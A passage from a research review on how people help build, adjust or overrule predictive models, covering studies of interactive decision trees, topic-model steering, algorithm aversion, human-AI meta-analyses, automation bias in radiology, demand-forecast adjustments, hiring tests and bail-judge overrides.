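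Tam and colleagues wanted to explain why the person had done better. They returned to an earlier study in which a researcher had built a tree to classify 68 videos of faces as angry, surprised, sad or smiling. That tree had also compared favourably with C4.5's. They tried to measure the researcher's extra knowledge in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

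They assumed that 7.4 billion people could each make four expressions in five distinguishable ways, which gives 148 billion possible videos. Picking out one of these takes 37.1 bits. They then multiplied this number by the share of possible videos covered by the algorithm's data or the researcher's knowledge. The result for the algorithm was 0.0000000085 bits, assuming it lost half the information in the 68 videos. The result for the researcher was 7.4 bits, or 871 million times as much.

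Nearly all of that figure depends on assuming that the researcher could imagine one version of each expression on the face of anyone in the world. If we count only the 68 videos and the faces of 200 acquaintances, the same arithmetic gives a ratio of about 120. It is also doubtful that someone who knows a tenth of the possible videos has a tenth of the bits needed to identify one. Tam and colleagues caution that having knowledge available is different from using it. The calculation illustrates how much people may know beyond the data, but it can't predict how much more accurate their models will be.

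Their notes on what the two tree-builders did are more useful. The builder of the face tree relied partly on common sense, choosing the width of the mouth, the curve of the lips and the stillness of the brows to recognise a smile. The builder of the chart trees often chose a feature that measured how circles were arranged, knowing that bubble charts cluster them around the middle. This may be why losing most of the bubble charts did so little harm.

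Other habits depended less on knowledge of the subject. Both builders placed each split midway between two groups, to leave room for new cases, whereas C4.5 sometimes put it at the edge of one group. They also looked ahead to later branches before choosing the current one. A programmer could write either habit into an algorithm, and Tam and colleagues report that a later project used insights from the face study to improve several machine-learning methods. People lose this kind of advantage once it is automated, but they still know things about smiling that an algorithm can't learn from 68 videos.

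### How much damage an edit can do

*User Ex Machina* (Crisan and Correll, 2021) simulated users' actions in software to measure the effect of each one separately. It studied topic models, which group documents by the words they contain. These models find groups without labelled examples, so they are not predictive models in the usual sense, but analysts steer them in similar ways.

Crisan and Correll used 9,160 Reuters news articles that people had already sorted by subject. They built a baseline model, then ran 167 simulations that each changed one thing. Some changed how the text was prepared, for example by removing rare words. Others changed the number of topics, or merged or split topics afterwards. An impact score averaged the change across eight measures of the model's quality, from 0 for no change to a maximum of 1.

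Removing every word that appeared in fewer than 10% of the articles had an impact of 0.19, the largest of all. Leaving words in their original forms, instead of reducing "trading" and "traded" to a common root, had an impact of 0.01. Removing words that appeared in more than 75% of articles had almost no effect. Changing the number of topics also mattered less than Crisan and Correll expected. It had a large effect only when the change was drastic, such as asking for 7 topics when the articles covered about 65.

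A user would find it hard to learn from experience which actions are risky. When Crisan and Correll repeated the simulations on 10,000 summaries of research papers about COVID-19, removing very common words had the largest effect, although it had made almost no difference with the news articles. The charts in a typical display were not a reliable guide either, because they could look very different after a change that hardly affected the model, or fail to show one that did affect it.

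Nearly all the actions that changed the quality of the news model made it worse. This is weaker evidence against human input than it seems. Crisan and Correll had already used the correct labels to tune the baseline, so it had more room to get worse than to improve. Many of the simulated actions were also random, such as merging randomly chosen topics, whereas a person would usually merge topics that looked alike. The simulations show how easily changes made without a good reason can harm a model.

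### Turning an action into a change in the model

Even when a user has a good reason for a change, its effect depends on how the software interprets it. Suppose an analyst removes the word "bank" from a topic about rivers. As Crisan and Correll point out, the software could delete the word from every document and refit the model, or reduce its probability in that topic alone. It could also hide the word on the screen without changing the model. Many topic-modelling systems make only superficial changes of this sort, so the analyst feels in control without having changed anything that matters.

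Crisan, Shang and Brochu (2023), in *Eliciting Model Steering Interactions from Users via Data and Visual Design Probes*, asked 20 data analysts how they would want to steer a model by moving and recolouring points on charts. The points represented 50 films that a model had supposedly sorted by genre, with some deliberate mistakes, such as labelling *Dr. Strangelove* a romance. The researchers played the part of the software and responded to each change, so the study could show what people wanted to do but not whether their changes would improve a model.

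One of the films was *Die Hard*, an action film set on Christmas Eve. It was labelled a holiday film in the data, but the model predicted action. Twelve of the analysts considered it only an action film, seven thought it was both, and one was unsure. If they had all been helping to build the same model, they would have given it contradictory labels, and the seven would have needed a model that allowed a film to have two genres. Some disagreements between a person and a model are about what the categories mean. More data won't settle those, so somebody has to decide how to define the categories.

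Neural networks pose another problem, because their internal features may mean nothing to the user. *LIMEADE* (2020) describes software that explains a prediction with a list of features people can understand, such as words. When the user says that one of them should count for more or less, the software generates artificial examples that represent the advice, adds them to the training data and retrains the network. This lets people give advice about a model without understanding its internal features, though the advice may be wrong.

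*Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, July 2026) classified 184 papers presented at the main visualization conference between 2016 and 2025 by what people did with the visual analytics systems they described. In 60% of the papers, users took concrete actions through the system. Another 12.5% described actions that people took outside the system, for instance by writing code, and 12% only suggested actions that users might take. The remaining 15% reported no actions, mostly because the system was meant only to help people understand a model.

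When people steered a model during development, they most often adjusted hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. People adjusted hyperparameters in 39 of the workflows that Xing and colleagues identified, changed features in 28, selected samples in 25 and edited data in 20. Hyperparameters seem an odd use of human effort, because choosing them rarely takes knowledge of the subject and software can try many values.

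The tools were also mainly for evaluating existing models and gave less support for preparing the data. But Crisan and Correll found the largest effects in data preparation, and a ward nurse could help at that stage by explaining what a strange code means.

Xing and colleagues conclude that their survey provides "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual analytics in machine learning. The survey is good evidence that researchers have built many ways for people to intervene, but like the earlier one by Lu and colleagues, it counted interventions and did not measure whether they helped. A visualization conference is also more likely to publish systems in which visualization appears to help.

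### Leaving the work to software

Automated machine learning (AutoML) requires very little human involvement. Someone supplies a table of past cases, names the outcome to predict and chooses a measure of success. The software then tries many combinations of features, algorithms and hyperparameters, scores each on cases it did not use for fitting, and keeps the best. More advanced versions use earlier scores to choose which combinations to try next.

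Automatic search takes over much of the modelling step, including the hyperparameter tuning that was common in the survey by Xing and colleagues. However, they point out that somebody must still set the search's own hyperparameters, such as which algorithms to include and when to stop. People also have to decide what to predict, for example whether planned chemotherapy visits count as readmissions.

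The AI agents of 2025 and 2026, which are language models that can write and run code, can automate more of the job. Given a data file and a description of the task, an agent can clean the data, invent new features, train a model, check the model's score and revise its code. Unlike an ordinary AutoML program, it can also use general knowledge from its training text, so it doesn't need examples to connect smiling with the shape of the mouth.

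Agents may therefore reduce the value of the common sense that seems to have helped the tree-builders in Tam and colleagues' experiments. Local knowledge should remain useful for longer, because an agent won't learn from general reading that one ward started using a different diagnosis code last March, unless somebody has recorded the change where the agent can find it.

None of these studies compared an agent working alone with the same agent under human guidance, so they don't show how much guidance would add. A hospital could test this by giving an agent the same data several times, sometimes with written advice from nurses and sometimes without, and scoring every resulting model on the same unseen patients. Some of the runs without advice should get extra computing time. Otherwise, the advice might appear to help only because the agent had another chance to improve its work.

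### When human input is worth having

The best reason to involve people in building a model is that they know something the data don't contain. The artificial problem that Ware and colleagues built and the missing bubble charts both suggest this, as does the example of the engineer who knows which of Bob's emails she wants in which folder. In each case, the person adds information that an algorithm could not have recovered from the same data with more searching.

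That knowledge is more valuable when labels are scarce, because there is less data to replace it. The evidence comes mainly from one person's decision trees, but there is reason to expect the same more widely, because features are more likely to look predictive by chance when there are few labels. The advantage should shrink as labels accumulate, as it did with the largest training set of charts.

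Having few variables is a weaker reason to have people help build a model. People can then build models about as accurate as an algorithm's, so their help doesn't improve accuracy. But a small model built by hand will usually be easier to understand, as Ware and colleagues note. That may be worth the effort for a hospital that wants nurses to know when to distrust a score.

People have little to add when labels are plentiful and many variables interact, and they can do harm by editing a model in response to a single mistake. Wu and colleagues warn about this kind of edit. For example, a doctor might delete a feature because of one odd prediction. If a nurse explains that a feature records a billing habit, however, that reason applies to every patient with that code.

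The hospital would also learn more by asking the nurses which facts matter before showing them any of the model's results. If a nurse sees the results first and then recommends the features that seem to work, the advice partly repeats what was already in the training data, and the model uses the same evidence twice.

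## Experiments in which people adjust a finished prediction

Most people who work with a predictive model had no say in building it. They receive a finished number, such as a patient's risk of readmission, and can use it, change it or ignore it. Psychologists have found that people rely on such predictions both too little and too much. Algorithm aversion means avoiding a model that is more accurate than the human alternative, often after seeing it make a mistake. Automation bias means following a system's output when available evidence shows that it is wrong.

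*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) starts from an experiment the same researchers published a year earlier. Most participants were willing to rely on an algorithm when they knew nothing about its record. Once they had seen it make mistakes, they were much more likely to choose a human's forecasts, even if they had also seen the algorithm beat the human. Since every forecasting model makes mistakes, people who react this way will reject almost all models.

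### Letting people change the forecasts

The 2016 paper tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could alter its forecasts. In Study 1, 288 people forecast the percentile (the percentage of other students outscored) that each of 20 real high school students had reached on a maths test. Participants saw the same nine facts about each student that a statistical model used. Analysts had built the model with data from thousands of students, and participants knew that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy.

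One group chose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own, and 32% chose the model. In another group, people who chose the model could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In a third group, they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, and 73% chose it. People in a fourth group did not have to choose. They all saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked. The first group made larger errors than any of the others.

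Study 2 tested how small the permitted adjustments could be. Among 816 people recruited online, 47% chose the model when they could not change it. When they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the figures were 71%, 71% and 68%. People didn't even use all the freedom they had. Those allowed 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by 5.0 on average, and those allowed 2 moved them by 1.3. (In an earlier working paper, which had four studies, Dietvorst and colleagues numbered this one Study 3.)

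### Whether the adjustments helped

People who could adjust the model's forecasts did better than people who had to use them unchanged or not at all, because more of them chose to use the model. This result doesn't show whether their adjustments improved the forecasts. To judge that, we have to compare the adjusted forecasts with the model's original ones.

In Study 3, Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 participants make two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, they randomly assigned people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. The unchanged forecasts had the smallest errors. Their advantage over forecasts with limited adjustments was small enough to be chance, but people who adjusted freely did significantly worse than the model.

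Participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for the second round.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

The table is weaker evidence than the first round because its first two rows are too close to tell apart and people chose their own methods. Both rounds suggest that small adjustments made little difference and large ones made the forecasts worse, as one would expect when people have no information that the model lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that participants often made the forecasts worse, but argue that this may be worthwhile if it leads more people to use the model.

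Combining these errors with the choices in Study 2 gives a rough estimate of the effect on accuracy. If 47% of people use an unchangeable model and the rest use their own forecasts, the average error is 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 = 21.5. If 71% use the adjustable model, the average falls to 19.8. Offering the adjustable model gives a lower average error unless people's changes raise the model's error above about 20.3, which is roughly its error when people could adjust it freely. If everybody used the model unchanged, the average error would be 18.2, lower than under either option.

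The comparison that matters to a hospital depends on whether its staff can ignore the model. If nurses decide whether to look at the readmission scores, letting them make small changes to the scores could lead more nurses to use them, which would improve the hospital's predictions. If software draws up the call list automatically, the hospital already benefits from the model, so adjustments are worth making only if they improve the list.

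In Study 3, people who could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round were more satisfied with the process than those who had to use them unchanged. When choosing a method for the second round, 30% of those who had been able to make adjustments picked the unchanged model, compared with 12% of those who had used it unchanged. People may be more willing to give up control after having had some. But those who had used the model unchanged had never made their own forecasts, so they had not seen how large their own errors would be, which may also explain the difference.

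### How little control is enough

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over a forecast but care little about how much. Consistent with this, a review by Burton and colleagues (2020) lists a lack of perceived control among five causes of algorithm aversion, according to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024). People also want control over forecasts made by other people. In a further experiment with 2,014 observations, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people an algorithm's forecasts and others another person's, describing both as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who accepted the algorithm's from 46% to 69%, and the share who accepted the person's from 21% to 41%.

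A hospital manager can get the benefit of giving staff slight control over a model's predictions without misleading them. In the experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants knew how far they could adjust the model's forecasts, had to type out a sentence describing the limit, and earned money according to the adjusted forecasts. Even when they could move the forecasts by only 2 percentiles, 68% chose the model. It would be deceptive to let staff believe that their changes mattered if the software discarded them. Staff would spend time on adjustments that had no effect, and might be blamed for decisions they could not influence.

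Even when people are told the true limit on their adjustments, they can overestimate their influence. Suppose a hospital telephones every patient with a predicted risk of 30% or more, and nurses may change each prediction by up to two percentage points. Their changes can affect who gets a call only when the original prediction is within about two points of 30%. A nurse who knows the limit but not the threshold could adjust hundreds of predictions without changing who gets a call, so the hospital should tell her both.

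A tight limit also prevents people from making the overrides that are most likely to help. Somebody who knew that Meehl's professor had broken his leg could lower the predicted chance of a cinema trip only from 90% to 88%. Limiting the number of overrides instead of their size would allow for such cases, and in Study 1 nearly as many people chose the model under that kind of limit. In their working paper, Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that limiting the size may be better, because people who could overrule ten forecasts moved those forecasts further. That makes sense for the maths test, where nobody had extra information. A ward nurse sometimes has it, and a few large overrides would probably be more useful to her than many small ones.

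### A replication with bicycle rentals

The main result has held up in a different task. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour from the weather, the time and the type of day. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Average demand was 190 bicycles, and the model was off by about 80. When people could not change the model's predictions, 51% chose to use it, compared with 74% when they could adjust the predictions by up to 50 bicycles. Showing people how the model worked had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

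Of the 68 participants who predicted more accurately than the model, 67 had seen its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people who see a model's predictions can find and correct its mistakes, but it could also be luck. About 165 people could both see and change the predictions, so around 40% of them beat the model. A similar share could have beaten it with no skill, because small random changes would reduce the total error over 20 predictions almost as often as they increased it.

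These experiments show how people without training or special knowledge behave when they have a few dollars at stake. Dietvorst and colleagues say that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative. A nurse's experience might make her adjustments better, and she may also trust her own judgement more and so make larger ones.

### Pooling the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a nurse does with a readmission score.

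The experiments used different measures of success, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a diagnostic test is 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. Zero means no difference, and a negative g means the combination did worse.

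AI usually helped people do better than they did alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But on average, the combination was less accurate than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). In this report's terms, the experiments showed augmentation but not complementarity (which Vaccaro and colleagues call "synergy").

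The average conceals large differences, and Vaccaro and colleagues looked for characteristics of the experiments, called moderators, that could account for them.

| Experiments | g compared with the better of person or AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text | 0.19 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI alone | 0.46 |

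The result for creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. People mostly use predictive models to choose among options, and the combination of person and AI did worse on tasks of that kind. Neither the type of participant nor showing people the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

The last two rows of the table match the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, in which complementarity appeared only when clinicians were at least as accurate as the AI. The same pattern appeared in a set of experiments that used a single design for two tasks, detecting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People judged 55% of the reviews correctly on their own and 69% with the AI, which was less accurate than the AI alone. They identified 81% of the birds correctly on their own and 90% with the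 AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People may also have had very little to contribute on the reviews.

An average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that nearly 98% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The baseline is also slightly too high when a person and an AI are about equally good, because it uses whichever did better in the experiment, whereas a hospital has to choose between them beforehand. This can't explain the large losses in experiments where the AI was much better than the person.

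### The 2026 update

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since built a meta-analysis that adds new experiments automatically (*AutoAnalysis*, 2026). Its October 2026 version covers 420 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text or images, such as chatbots). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 1,955 comparisons), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, 171 comparisons). Excluding experiments with unusual results reduced this loss to −0.20.

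The new analysis's results are strikingly similar to the 2024 results, even though the two share almost no studies. But the new analysis excludes simple predictive models and classifiers, so it provides little evidence about tools like a hospital's readmission score. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that the 2024 analysis consists mostly of older and often simple systems, which may not represent collaboration with current AI. That makes the 2024 analysis more relevant to predictive analytics.

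Only 54 of the 451 new experiments that compared people with and without AI also provided a comparison with the AI alone, so few can show whether a person should be involved at all. The moderators resembled those of 2024, with AI helping people more when it was better than they were. Combinations also did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as ideas to test, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Small experiments also reported larger benefits over people alone, so the estimate of 0.53 may be too high.

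AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis. They searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check, and had an agent built on another company's model repeat the checks. This agent agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers. That is reassuring, but nearly 10% of all the papers could still contain mistakes even if a sample of 30 has none, and two AI models could misread the same table in the same way.

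### Following wrong advice

People lose accuracy when they defer too much to a model, as well as when they ignore a good one. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 breast X-rays and assign each a standard category, which helps determine the patient's next step. Beside each X-ray, the radiologists saw a category that they believed came from an AI system. This category was correct for the first ten X-rays, which gave them reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

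| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for over 15 years on average, got more than half of the X-rays wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The Radiological Society of North America reported these results in a press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

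The radiologists also got about a fifth of the X-rays wrong when the suggestion was right. If the rates in the table held throughout the last 40 X-rays, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time and the very experienced ones about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The inexperienced radiologists therefore did worse than the supposed AI, because they followed too many wrong suggestions and rejected too many right ones.

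The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated. A real system might make fewer mistakes, or mistakes that are easier to spot. Every X-ray also came with a suggestion, so the drop from 80% to 20% combines the help radiologists got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

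A smaller experiment isolates the harm from an AI's mistakes by having people read the same scans with and without it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for dangerous bulges in the brain's blood vessels. On some scans without a bulge, the AI marked a harmless feature as one. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. There were too few readings to show that the AI's mistakes don't affect experts, especially given how experts did with the X-rays.

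Dratsch suggested in the press release that hospitals could show the system's confidence, teach users how it reaches its results and make them feel accountable for their decisions. All three are reasonable to try, but the 2024 meta-analysis gives little reason to expect that displaying confidence would help much. A hospital could also have radiologists record their own reading before they see the AI's. This would show how often they changed a correct answer, though it would not stop them from doing so.

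### When people improved on the software

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people did add value. In a classroom game, 69 participants decided how much stock of a product to order in each period. Ordering too little lost sales, and ordering too much added storage costs. An algorithm estimated demand from past sales and recommended an order. In some versions, a language model received this recommendation and proposed its own order, with reasons. Each participant was to play three games based on real sales data, with a different kind of help in each.

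| Who set the orders | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Person who saw the algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model that saw the algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person who saw both recommendations | 0.534 |
| Language model with a person's written guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

The score is a standardised measure of profit. People improved on the algorithm, and they improved on the language model when they had its advice and made the final decision. Both differences were statistically significant in tests that Baek and colleagues had preregistered.

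Participants in these games had information that the algorithm could not use. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock in transit and so recommended ordering too little. People could notice that a delivery was long overdue and order more. In another, participants ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached. Like the broken leg, the missing deliveries made the algorithm's assumptions wrong. In the maths test, by contrast, the model had already used everything that participants knew.

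The algorithm was fairly easy to beat in these games because it assumed steady demand and reliable deliveries, and each game began with only five past sales figures. In separate simulations without people, Baek and colleagues found that it beat the language model when demand was steady, because the language model sometimes treated random noise as a trend. People might make the same mistake. The experiment had no group that worked without recommendations, so Baek and colleagues use people with the algorithm's help as their "human alone" baseline. The results show that people improved on the algorithm, but they don't show how much the algorithm improved on unaided people.

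Baek and colleagues also wanted to know how many individuals benefited from the language model. A good average could arise if weak players copied it and strong players ignored it, with nobody doing better than they or the model would have done separately. Nobody played the same game both with and without the language model, so they compared groups. Let F_a(t) be the share of people for whom the better of their own score and the language model's is at most t, and let F_b(t) be the share who score at most t when they work with it. Then:

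share who benefit ≥ the largest value of F_a(t) − F_b(t)

For example, if 70% would score 0.5 or less under the first arrangement and 20% do under the second, at least 50% must have benefited. The estimated minimum was 60% in one game, 36% in another and 30% in the third. The two smaller figures are less impressive than they seem because, with only about 20 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points between groups that didn't really differ.

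The language model scored slightly lower with written guidance than without it, although written guidance comes closest to the steering that Dawes's argument favours. Guidance came every four periods, which may have been too late to deal with a missing delivery. Baek and colleagues also note that a better way of turning advice into orders could change the result.

The language model was also about as good as people at correcting the algorithm, scoring 0.482 to their 0.466. Like people, it had an advantage over the algorithm because it could read the product description and reason about late deliveries. People still improved its orders, partly because it sometimes failed to detect that deliveries had gone missing. The simulations used small, fast models such as Gemini 3 Flash, and a stronger model might detect more of the missing deliveries without help.

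## Working systems whose predictions staff can overrule

Unlike researchers running an experiment, organisations that use predictive models often don't know the right answer to every case. If a bail judge overrules a model and jails a defendant, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court. This is the selective-labels problem, in which staff decisions determine which cases have recorded outcomes.

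Suppose a model recommends that a judge release 100 defendants. She releases 80 of them, jails the other 20, and releases 20 people the model would have jailed. Of the 80, 8 miss a court date or get arrested again, and so do 4 of the 20 she added, so her misconduct rate is 12%. If she had followed the model, the rate could have been between 8% (if none of the 20 she jailed would have misbehaved) and 28% (if all of them would have). Her overrides lowered the rate only if more than 4 of those 20 would have misbehaved, which the court can't observe because they were in jail.

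The 10% rate among the 80 leaves out the 20 people the judge jailed. Treating it as the model's own rate would make the model look better than it is if she had good reason to worry about them.

### Sales forecasts, where the outcome is known

Companies that forecast sales mostly avoid the problem, because they learn how much they sold whether or not anyone changed the forecast, though sales understate demand when a shop runs out of stock. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies: a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. At each company, software forecast demand for every product from past sales, and staff could then change the forecast. The researchers compared both versions with actual sales.

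In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to bring larger improvements, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives the errors in detail. Each error is the absolute difference between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales.

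| Adjustment | Average error, software | Average error, adjusted | Median error, software | Median error, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Three manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast, the median error fell slightly but the average error rose, because some of the raised forecasts were far too high. For 34% of the raised forecasts, sales were lower than the software's original forecast. Percentage error exaggerates the difference in accuracy between raising and lowering forecasts, since a forecast can be too high by any percentage but too low by at most 100%. Downward adjustments also did better on median error, which is less sensitive to this.

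Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. They calculate that adjustments at the three manufacturers lowered the average error by 3.6 percentage points, and would have lowered it by over 20 points if the companies had banned upward adjustments. The second figure seems to count only the forecasts that staff lowered, whose average error fell by 20.3 points. Averaged over all the forecasts that staff adjusted, the improvement under a ban would have been about 9 points, still more than double what the companies achieved. Fildes and Goodwin think a ban would be unrealistic for most companies.

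The retailer's staff score very badly in the table, but the numbers they called forecasts were often estimates of a level of demand that sales would rarely exceed, made so that the shops would not run out. It is unfair to score these estimates as predictions of the most likely sales. Calling them forecasts was also risky for the retailer, because a manager in another department could have mistaken them for such predictions. Anyone who wants to judge overrides first has to find out what the staff were trying to achieve.

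Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large adjustments do better because making one takes courage. A planner who changes a forecast drastically will have to explain it if it goes wrong, and so probably has a good reason. Planners seemed to make some small adjustments mainly to show that they were doing their job. At the manufacturers, staff chose the right direction for 74% of the larger upward adjustments and 55% of the smaller ones. For downward adjustments, the figures were 79% and 63%.

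This is evidence against limiting the size of overrides, which Dietvorst and colleagues did in their experiments. At these companies, such a limit would have allowed the tweaks and blocked many of the adjustments that helped most.

More recent evidence is less favourable to planners. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products. Large downward adjustments again tended to help, but evidence that staff made good use of information the software lacked was weak. They seemed instead to respond to irrelevant cues. A statistical correction for bias improved the adjusted forecasts, and a company could apply one too if it kept records of both the original and adjusted forecasts.

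### Hiring managers who overrule a test

A firm learns how long an applicant would stay only by hiring them, so hiring records have the selective-labels problem. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red based on the answers that had best predicted success among earlier workers. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. The data from after the firms introduced the test cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

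The researchers measured the quality of a hire mainly by how long the person stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because they paid for several weeks of training, and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*. Among workers who left, green hires stayed 12 days longer than yellow hires, who stayed 18 days longer than red hires.

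Hoffman and colleagues counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Nobody knows how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, so the researchers couldn't judge each exception and instead compared managers who had similar pools of applicants. Hires left sooner under managers who made more exceptions. They should have stayed longer if managers made exceptions only when they knew something that the test had missed. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, although some exceptions may have been wise.

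The comparison has weaknesses because nobody randomly assigned managers more or less freedom. The data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have made an exception. Some managers may also have made exceptions because their green applicants were unusually weak. The researchers tried to limit both problems statistically. They also checked whether managers were accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers, but found no sign of this in the data on output per hour, which covered about a quarter of the hires.

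### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) deals better with the missing outcomes, because it studies a court in a large mid-Atlantic US city that assigned cases to judges almost at random. A points system uses facts such as the defendant's age and criminal record to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The judge sees the scores with a recommendation and then decides. By law, judges may consider only these two risks, so the researchers knew what the judges were supposed to aim for.

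They measured the effect of a judge's overrides as M − A. M is the misconduct rate among the defendants the judge released. A is what the rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. A positive result means the overrides made decisions worse. The release rates have to match because otherwise a strict judge would look skilled just for releasing fewer people.

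The court's records contain M but not A, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed. Angelova and colleagues estimated A from the differences between judges. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 70% see a misconduct rate of 8%, those who release 80% see 9%, and those who release 90% see 10%. Since each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, a straight line through these points suggests that the rate would be 11% if a judge released every defendant below that score. The researchers repeated this for a range of score cut-offs to match the judges' different release rates.

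This relies on the line continuing in the same direction beyond the most lenient judges, though other ways of extending it gave similar results. The alternative is to assume first the best and then the worst about every jailed defendant, as in the example of the 100 defendants. That is almost useless here, because it only shows that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

By these estimates, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have had a lower misconduct rate by choosing at random when to override it. The 10% who did better than the algorithm were both more accurate and fairer. They achieved complementarity, assuming they would not have done even better without the algorithm.

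The better judges resembled the weaker judges in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way, but they used other information differently. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

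Angelova and colleagues call this evidence about the judges' reasons suggestive, but it fits the idea that people improve on a model only when they have relevant information that the model lacks. All the judges had extra information, but most of them would have done better without it.

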